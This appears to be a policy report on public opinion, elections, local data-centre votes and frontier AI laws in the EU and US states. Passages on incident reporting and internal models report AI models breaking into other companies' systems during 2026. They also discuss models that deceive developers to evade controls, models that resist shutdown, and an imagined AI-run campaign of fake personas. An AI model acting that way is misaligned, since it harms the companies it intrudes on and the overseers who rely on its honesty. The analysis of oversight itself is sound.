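Survey results also depend on the answers offered. Annenberg found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 registered voters for the news service The Center Square, 45% said there was "too little" regulation, but 19% chose none of the three main answers, compared with about 1% in Annenberg's survey. Among people who gave one of those answers, the figures are 66% for Annenberg and 56% for The Center Square, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 10. The remaining difference could come from the wording, the dates or the samples, since Annenberg surveyed adult citizens and The Center Square's poll covered registered voters.

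### Opinion outside the United States

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, which asks people around the world about AI every other month. One round had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country, which is far too few to describe opinion in any one country. The non-profit's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, although people distrusted the companies that build them. This makes it harder to treat distrust of the companies as a rejection of AI.

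Opinion has also moved in different directions. Stanford HAI cites Ipsos surveys in 30 countries, in many of which the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. In the United States, Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Distrust between countries would also complicate any joint decision. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which respondents trusted their own government most on AI governance and their rival's least.

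### What a survey cannot show

A survey records people's opinions whether or not they know much about the subject. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. When Bryson Gillette tested people on 16 questions about what AI can already do, only 24% got 12 or more right. Of these high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. This does not prove that learning about AI makes people worry, because the test partly measured awareness of the dangers. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Deliberative polls test the effect of learning better because they question the same people before and after discussion.

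It is also hard to tell how strongly people feel. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent. But respondents give up nothing by calling an issue urgent, and they would probably say the same about health care or crime.

Public support can fall quickly when people consider what they might have to pay. FiftyPlusOne describes a poll that asked supporters of a local data centre whether they would still want it if it raised household costs. At $5 a month, nearly a third changed their minds, and at $50, only a third still supported it. Support for slowing AI might shrink in the same way. The Gallup question asked people to accept slower development but did not mention possible downsides, such as a later cure for a disease or a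 smaller pension.

### A test for "strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence does not define the "strong public buy-in" it requires. In a usable test, pollsters would ask about a particular decision, such as whether companies may, under specified safeguards, train a system expected to outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks. Respondents would first read about the main benefits and drawbacks, along with expert estimates of the risk. Supporters and opponents of development would each choose a polling firm, and each firm would word the question itself and put it to at least 2,000 people.

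The public would count as having agreed if at least 60% of all respondents said yes under both wordings, and again six months later. "Not sure" would count as a no, because someone who is unsure has not agreed. At least half the supporters of each main party would also have to say yes, so that one party could not carry the decision alone. Random error on a sample of 2,000 is about two points either way, so each poll would have to show about 62%. The 60% threshold is a judgement, but some margin over half is sensible for a decision that people may be unable to reverse.

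Superhuman AI would fail this test today. In Bryson Gillette's poll, only 16% of adults thought companies should develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Another 16% had ambiguous views, 30% said it should never be developed, and about 34% would accept it only after proof that it was safe and controllable. If that proof arrived and those with ambiguous views also said yes, support would reach about 66%. The test is therefore demanding but possible to pass, and nearly all the added support would have to come from better evidence of safety. Passing would show only that Americans approve, but it could trigger a vote in a legislature or a referendum, which could then give permission.

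### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. Voters encountered AI as a campaign issue mostly through data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community.

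Yet only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll named data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The two findings are compatible because a voter can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. Reason adds that electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centres, so some voters who are angry about data centres may have named the cost of living instead.

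It is much less clear that data centres won votes for Democrats. A Hart Research exit poll gave them a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) notes that a campaign group, Climate Power, released the poll. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message.

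*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by researchers at the University of Massachusetts, argues that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry may have hurt them. The researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% opposed a local data centre, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. But a survey taken three months before the election cannot show that the issue changed anyone's vote, and CBS found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted mainly for their party. AI probably helped Democrats a little, but President Trump and the cost of living were the main factors in the election.

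### What the industry's money bought

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

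The table combines figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). It also includes Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future) and about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
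| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (mostly or wholly Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary (Public First) | Marques lost the general election |
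| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary (Public First) | Ricketts won |

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. He and Lasher both campaigned on AI safety, so voters in the district had no real chance to choose between stricter and looser regulation. This made Bores's defeat in June less of a victory for Leading the Future than it appeared.

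The other losses are also weak evidence about AI, because most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. White calculates that crypto and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of twelve competitive races, at a cost of $74.7 million. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio race, so the total shows little about AI.

Political money can also buy influence without changing an election result. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where the winner may still feel grateful to a donor. Some of its spending was hard for voters to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal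 disclosure rules.

### Why an election is a blunt instrument

Suppose that 70 of 100 voters want stricter rules for frontier AI, but only three of them decide their vote on it. Based on all other issues, 52 voters prefer a candidate who opposes the rules. If all three AI voters were among those 52, they would switch sides and the candidate would lose 49 to 51. If only one was among them, the candidate would win 51 to 49, even though 70% of voters disagreed with the candidate about AI. In both cases, the other 67 supporters' views on AI would not affect the outcome.

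An election also doesn't give the majority precise instructions. Someone who voted for a Democrat in Ohio may have wanted cheaper electricity, a halt to superintelligence or a different president. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, say AI was rarely the headline issue, but they expect the result to affect how much computing power becomes available and how governments regulate AI. Members of the new Congress will decide on AI bills without knowing which of these things their voters wanted.

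### Local votes on data centres

A ballot measure removes this problem by putting one question to the voters. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that local voters decided 41 measures on data centres on the day of the midterms and favoured limits in 40 of them. They passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an initiative to require reviews of certain developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury among the Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power.

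Residents of Janesville, Wisconsin, collected signatures to put a citizens' initiative on the ballot about a data centre proposed for a former General Motors site. Voters approved a rule that any such development costing more than $450 million must win a further public vote. The project can still go ahead, but the developer must first persuade the town's voters. This resembles L4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, because a set condition triggers a binding process without officials having to choose to consult the public.

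Grove City, Ohio, passed a broader initiative. It requires voter approval for any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over 500,000 gallons of water daily. It also set enforceable standards for a development's effects on the community. Unlike most definitions of superintelligence, these thresholds are easy to check before building starts.

Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a measure to uphold a resolution their village had already passed. The resolution set out terms to guide the village's negotiations with the data centre company EdgeConneX. The vote removed the basis for those negotiations but did not ban data centres from the village.

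Some other votes, such as those in Illinois communities, were advisory, so officials are free to ignore the results. Bonatesta does not give turnout for individual measures, so it is hard to say how much of each community voted. Turnout was probably much higher than it would have been in a separate local vote, because the measures shared a ballot with the midterms.

### Does refusing sites control frontier AI?

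By refusing every data centre, the public could in principle deprive developers of the computing power they need to train larger models. The votes of 2026 fall far short of that. The United States has more than 19,000 municipalities, and a developer turned away by one can try another, or another country. The bans also mostly stop new buildings, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centres in operation, according to Trapnell.

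A town also has no say over what the computers do. The same building might train a frontier model, answer chatbot questions or store hospital records. If space became scarce, a developer might keep its best sites for training and ration ordinary use. The refusals would then reduce access to AI more than they slowed its development.

Most voters do not seem to be objecting to frontier AI. When University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their views of local data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental harm and 15% mentioned quality of life, such as noise. Annenberg's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months of that year while demand for AI regulation held steady, which suggests that the two attitudes can move separately. A company that paid for its own power station and recycled its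 water might win over many opponents without changing its models.

Enough refusals could still matter. Delays and higher costs would slow every developer that relies on new American sites, and with them the overall pace of development, which no single company controls. States could do much more than towns. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions on data centres. A moratorium in all three states would be a far more serious obstacle than a ban in Conneaut.

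Communities could also attach conditions to their permission. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. A town would find it harder to require safety tests in this way, because the owner of the building may only rent computers to the company that trains the model, and the council would struggle to judge the tests. Local votes give people real control over where data centres go and some influence over how fast the industry can grow, but almost none over which models companies train, use internally or release.

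### When AI helps to write the question

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) warns that AI could make citizens' initiatives much cheaper and more frequent. It can draft a legally sound proposal, identify likely petition signers and tailor an appeal to each voter. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI-run campaign uses fake personas, including neighbours and retired soldiers, to pass a mass deportation law with 58% of the vote. Every signature and vote is valid, but the campaign has misled voters about how many other citizens support the law.

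The scenario is fictional, and some of his real examples are weak, such as the Brexit vote of 2016, which took place years before modern chatbots existed. Expensive persuasion also often fails, as the industry's poor results in the midterms illustrate. But collecting signatures has traditionally taken hard work, which filters out proposals that few people care about. If AI does most of that work, a full petition no longer shows that a campaign has many committed supporters.

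Votes on AI itself would have a further conflict of interest, because the companies facing regulation supply the chatbots that voters might ask for advice. If people trust those chatbots more than their representatives, as Global Dialogues found, even a slight slant in the answers could affect the result of a close vote. David Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms. He also thinks AI could improve direct democracy by helping citizens deliberate. AI drafting tools could help a few residents of a small town write a measure that survives a challenge from a developer's lawyers.

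## Laws that make developers disclose and submit to inspection

A legislature can order frontier developers to describe their safety practices, report accidents and answer officials' questions, whereas a town that votes on a data centre learns nothing about the models inside it. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that impose these duties, and the EU's law also gives officials some control.

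### How a frontier law works

All four frontier laws use training compute to determine which companies they apply to. A company can estimate its compute before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The states set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserve the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

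The developer must then write a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it reviews those steps before a release. The developer assesses each new model this way and publishes a summary. It also has to report serious incidents, and most of the laws forbid it from punishing employees who warn the authorities. Officials read the reports and can fine or sue the developer if it breaks the rules.

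Under the state laws, each company writes its own framework and no official has to approve it. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the state to penalise a large developer that fails to follow its framework, so a company takes on more legal risk the more it promises. A company can change its promises, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly.

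According to the findings in California's bill, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills and finds that the modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law while the most demanding ones failed. California's law probably changed little at the most careful companies. It matters more for companies that would otherwise publish nothing, and for any company that later wants to stop publishing.

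### The four laws compared

Only the EU and California laws apply today. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its own law in July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That law also takes effect in January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors.

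The table draws on the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows developers one way to comply. For the states, it draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
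| Threshold | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report incidents, summarise training data | Publish a framework and release reports, report incidents, summarise risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers | As California, but without whistleblower rules; file ownership details | As California, plus a yearly outside audit; file ownership details |
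| Incident deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General; reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; reports also go to the state emergency agency |
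| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million fine would be 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. The company might pay the California fine and carry on, although it would also have to explain the lawsuit to customers and investors.

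The EU also covers more kinds of harm. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commission statement that lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state laws cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A model that misled millions of voters would count as a risk under the EU's rules but not under California's, unless it also caused harm on that scale.

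Illinois also bars its cities from making their own rules for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this among the law's distinctive features, but California similarly restricts its local governments. An Illinois town cannot require safety tests for these models, though it can presumably still refuse a data centre.

### A model passes through the thresholds

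Suppose a company called Larch starts training a model in January 2027. It plans to use 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the initial training run and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Larch had $400 million in revenue in 2026.

If Larch wants to offer the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Larch knows this before it starts training. It may argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

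The initial run alone would put the model at 70% of the American threshold. The state laws also count later training, which puts it 20% over. California and New York include the computing power a company intends to use as well, so Larch becomes a frontier developer there on the first day of training.

Larch is not yet a "large" frontier developer, because its revenue was below $500 million. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not seek one if Larch failed to report an incident.

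Excusing companies from penalties based on revenue alone leaves a serious gap, because a young company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has much revenue. A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms paperwork, but an exemption from penalties should also depend on how much a company can spend.

In 2027 Larch's revenue rises to $600 million. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large developer, so it must have a framework and summarise the risks of using its models internally, and it can face penalties. From the end of March, 90 days later, Illinois also requires it to hire an auditor.

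If a rival reached the same abilities with only 9 × 10^25 FLOP by finding a more efficient method, the state laws would not cover its model. The EU's law would, and the Commission can designate even smaller models. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) presents 10,000 registered business users as a second automatic trigger, but in the Act that number is one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

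### What counts as an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three companies during security tests. Neither episode appears to have injured anyone, so California's law probably did not require the developers to report them.

The states count four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Three involve actual harm: theft of the model that causes injury or death, loss of control over the model that causes injury or death, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that harms nobody qualifies only if it involves this kind of deception.

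The EU's rules go further. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, whether or not anyone was hurt. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about their incidents before the public knew.

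A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares officials hundreds of trivial reports, but it can exclude near misses, which are often the best warning of a disaster. Airlines and air traffic controllers report near misses for this reason. A model that breaks into a real company's network without permission should count as an incident, even if it does no damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would drop the requirement of actual harm. Oddly, the draft also leaves out models that deceive their developers, which may be the most useful category in the state laws.

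A company that must report within 72 hours will often send incomplete information, while one that has 15 days can investigate first. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois still seems better, because all three states let a developer amend its report later, and an early warning may help other companies protect themselves.

The public will learn very little from the incident reports. California, New York and Illinois all exempt them from their public-records laws, and their agencies will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries. Anyone who wants to know which company had an accident will still have to rely on the press or the company. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029.

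### Employees who warn the authorities

A developer's report covers only the risks the developer chose to assess. Whistleblower protection helps employees reveal what the company left out, which the other duties cannot do.

California bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and show the complaints to directors every quarter.

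The weakness in California's AI whistleblower protections is that they apply only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training speed and happens to see a falsified test result may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois uses the same definition. CSIS points out that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

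### Who checks the developer's account

Legislators in California and New York considered making developers hire outside evaluators but decided against it, according to CSIS. New York's bill originally included the requirement, which met fierce opposition, and the signed version left it out. California legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and later removed it. Both laws now require a developer only to disclose how much it used outside evaluators.

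The Illinois General Assembly kept the audit requirement. From 2028, an auditor with expertise in frontier safety must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law's main safety and disclosure duties. The auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

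However, the audit tests whether the developer complies with the law, not whether the model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and receive an excellent report. The developer also selects and pays the auditor, which is an old problem in financial auditing. State officials receive a redacted report, and the law gives them no clear right to an unredacted copy, though it exempts any they hold from public-records requests. A private auditor may therefore know more about a developer than the attorney general who decides whether to sue it.

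The draft bill in Congress would go further on this point. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill would license auditors, have them judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, and allow a federal official to order extra audits after an incident. These would be improvements, but the bill is only a discussion draft and would also suspend some state laws.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

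The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). These powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

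The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which lets writers and artists, for instance, find out whether a company used their work. In an early check on compliance, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and thought that 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 7 August 2026). These numbers do not give an exact compliance rate, because one summary may cover several models and the group had to judge which models needed their own. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be lawful if the two were versions of a single model.

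The AI Accountability Lab gave most of the published summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, based on its own reading of the law. Many companies named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without stating which edition they had used. None listed the websites it had scraped itself, which anyone can easily confirm. The researchers also struggled to find the summaries, and the only one they found from a Chinese developer was MiniMax's.

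The Commission made its first formal move on 26 August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. No American state has comparable power to demand such answers without going to court.

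But nearly four months after its powers began, the Commission was still gathering information. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for staff who could verify claims about computing power and test results. Four months is a short time to build a case that can survive in court, but new frontier models come out so often that the Commission may finish investigating a model after its successor has replaced it.

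### Models that a company never sells

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. The paper quotes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Whether the Act covers unreleased models matters most for models that help to build their successors, since a developer may keep its most capable system for that purpose.

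On its face, the Act regulates models that a company places on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a research model used only by its own staff.

The opposite argument relies on Recital 97 of the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. This implies that the Act may cover an internal model that a product depends on. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in France, the model is plausibly essential to that service. A model that breaks into another company's computers may well affect the rights of people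 whose data is stored there.

The argument is stronger for a model that does routine work on a product than for an experimental one. Recitals cannot override the articles of a law, and a court might decide that the exclusion for research exempts internal models. Until a court or the Commission decides, a cautious developer would assume that the Act covers any internal model its products rely on.

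California's law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months. A developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, so they allow oversight by officials but not by the public.

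### What governments can test for themselves

A government that can test models does not have to rely on developers' claims about what those models can do. The United States and Britain both have institutes for this. According to CSIS, the American one, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre cannot require access if a company withdraws.

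The institutes could be a valuable source for legislators, who otherwise hear mainly from companies and campaigners. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* that drew on two years of testing. Legislators need this kind of evidence about which abilities are growing, and how quickly, to decide where to set a threshold. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to be tactful in public, and one that answers to ministers may have to withhold awkward findings. A law could require the institute to report to the legislature on a fixed schedule, with a confidential annex for the relevant committee.

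The EU's AI Act tries to give experts some independence from officials by setting up a Scientific Panel, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The Commission can ignore an alert, but it would have to defend that choice if the model later caused harm.

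Legal power to inspect a model is useful only if officials use it. IAPP reported that the Commission's spokesman said in the spring that it would obtain access to Anthropic's Mythos "if needed" once its powers began. Europe's difficulty in getting access before then shows how much it depended on the company.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The disclosure laws barely cover how much a developer's own models are speeding up its research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied this at Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

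Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but not the main reasons for it. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is a strong argument for outside evaluators, because someone who relied on the company's own report would have underestimated it.

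Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR, an outsider, examine sensitive data and publish an unwelcome judgement, which no state law in force required. But because the arrangement was voluntary, Anthropic decided what METR could see, what the public could read and whether METR may come back.

A few days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Securities law, which legislators wrote to protect investors, thus led Anthropic to disclose an important fact about frontier AI research.

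### How much secrecy is justified

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. Publishing a document that explains how to make AI research go faster could speed up every developer, including careless ones. Complete openness might also make developers less candid, since staff write differently when they know competitors will read their reports.

The same redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it serves safety and how much serves the business. The state laws let developers decide what to redact. A company may remove trade secrets and anything that threatens cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the documents it publishes. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But SB 53 gives California's officials no express right to read that version, so they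 might have to sue to get it.

Drug regulation suggests a better arrangement, since American regulators see a manufacturer's full trial data and manufacturing secrets, while the public sees the results and the reasons for approval. A frontier AI developer would likewise give the regulator its whole assessment, and the public would get the conclusion, the method and the range of uncertainty. If the developer wanted to withhold more from the public, an independent reviewer with access to the full text would decide. In the METR case, such a reviewer could at least have told the public whether the hidden evidence supported the estimate.

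The EU comes closer than the US states to full disclosure to a regulator, because the Commission can demand complete documents and must keep trade secrets confidential. That helps the Commission, but citizens still have to trust it. Elected representatives could do some of the checking that citizens can't. California lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, and Illinois has a similar rule, but neither law requires it. A small legislative committee with the right to see every report, like the committees that oversee intelligence agencies, would give voters someone to hold responsible.

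### Which decisions the laws reach

| Decision | What the laws do |
|---|---|
| Training | The EU requires notice of a run that will pass its threshold. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file ownership and contact details before they develop a frontier model there. No law requires permission to train. |
| Internal deployment | The states require large developers to assess the risks and report them in confidence. The EU's coverage is uncertain. |
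| Use in AI research | The states cover it only as part of internal use, and only if the developer assesses a catastrophic risk from it. |
| Release | All four laws require documentation by the time of release. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. |
| Access | The states require developers to publish general restrictions on use, but leave the choice of customers to them. The Commission can restrict access if a model breaks the rules or poses a serious risk. |
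| Pace | No law sets or limits it. |

The laws are weakest on AI research, where a developer could double its speed without having to tell the states. Legislators could correct this fairly easily by requiring the confidential summaries to say how much the company's own models have sped up its research and how the company knows. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office has begun to track the automation of AI research and presented its findings to two advisory bodies in November. Answering every three months would not slow developers down, and officials would learn of an acceleration like Anthropic's while it was happening.

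## Powers to delay, block or stop a model

An official who learns from a confidential report that a model is dangerous may have no power to stop it. The European Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market, but Congress has never given an American agency a power designed for this. Legislators, companies and campaigners have proposed five main designs for such a power.

| Design | Who must prove what | How fast | Who answers to voters |
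|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer must convince a regulator that the model is safe enough to train or release | The developer waits until the review ends | The elected government that appoints the regulator |
| Waiting period | Nobody has to prove anything, but officials can use the time to look for problems | A fixed number of days | The legislators who set its length |
| Order to correct | The regulator must identify a fault, and the developer must show that it has fixed it | Days to months | The elected government that appoints the regulator |
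| Emergency stop | An official must find an urgent danger and defend the finding afterwards | Hours or days | The official who signs the order, through the president |
| Injunction | A government or private plaintiff must persuade a judge that serious harm is likely | Days for a temporary order, often years for a final one | Almost nobody, because federal judges serve for life |

The designs differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. Under a licence the developer has to wait, while under the other four it eventually goes ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore delay harmless models under a licence and let dangerous ones through under an emergency power. Only a licence requires permission in advance, as the Statement on Superintelligence demands, though a regulator's permission falls far short of public consent.

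### What drug approval shows

American drug law has used most of these designs. In 1937 a company sold a medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent that killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress replaced the waiting period with a licence by requiring the FDA to actively approve a new drug before it could be sold.

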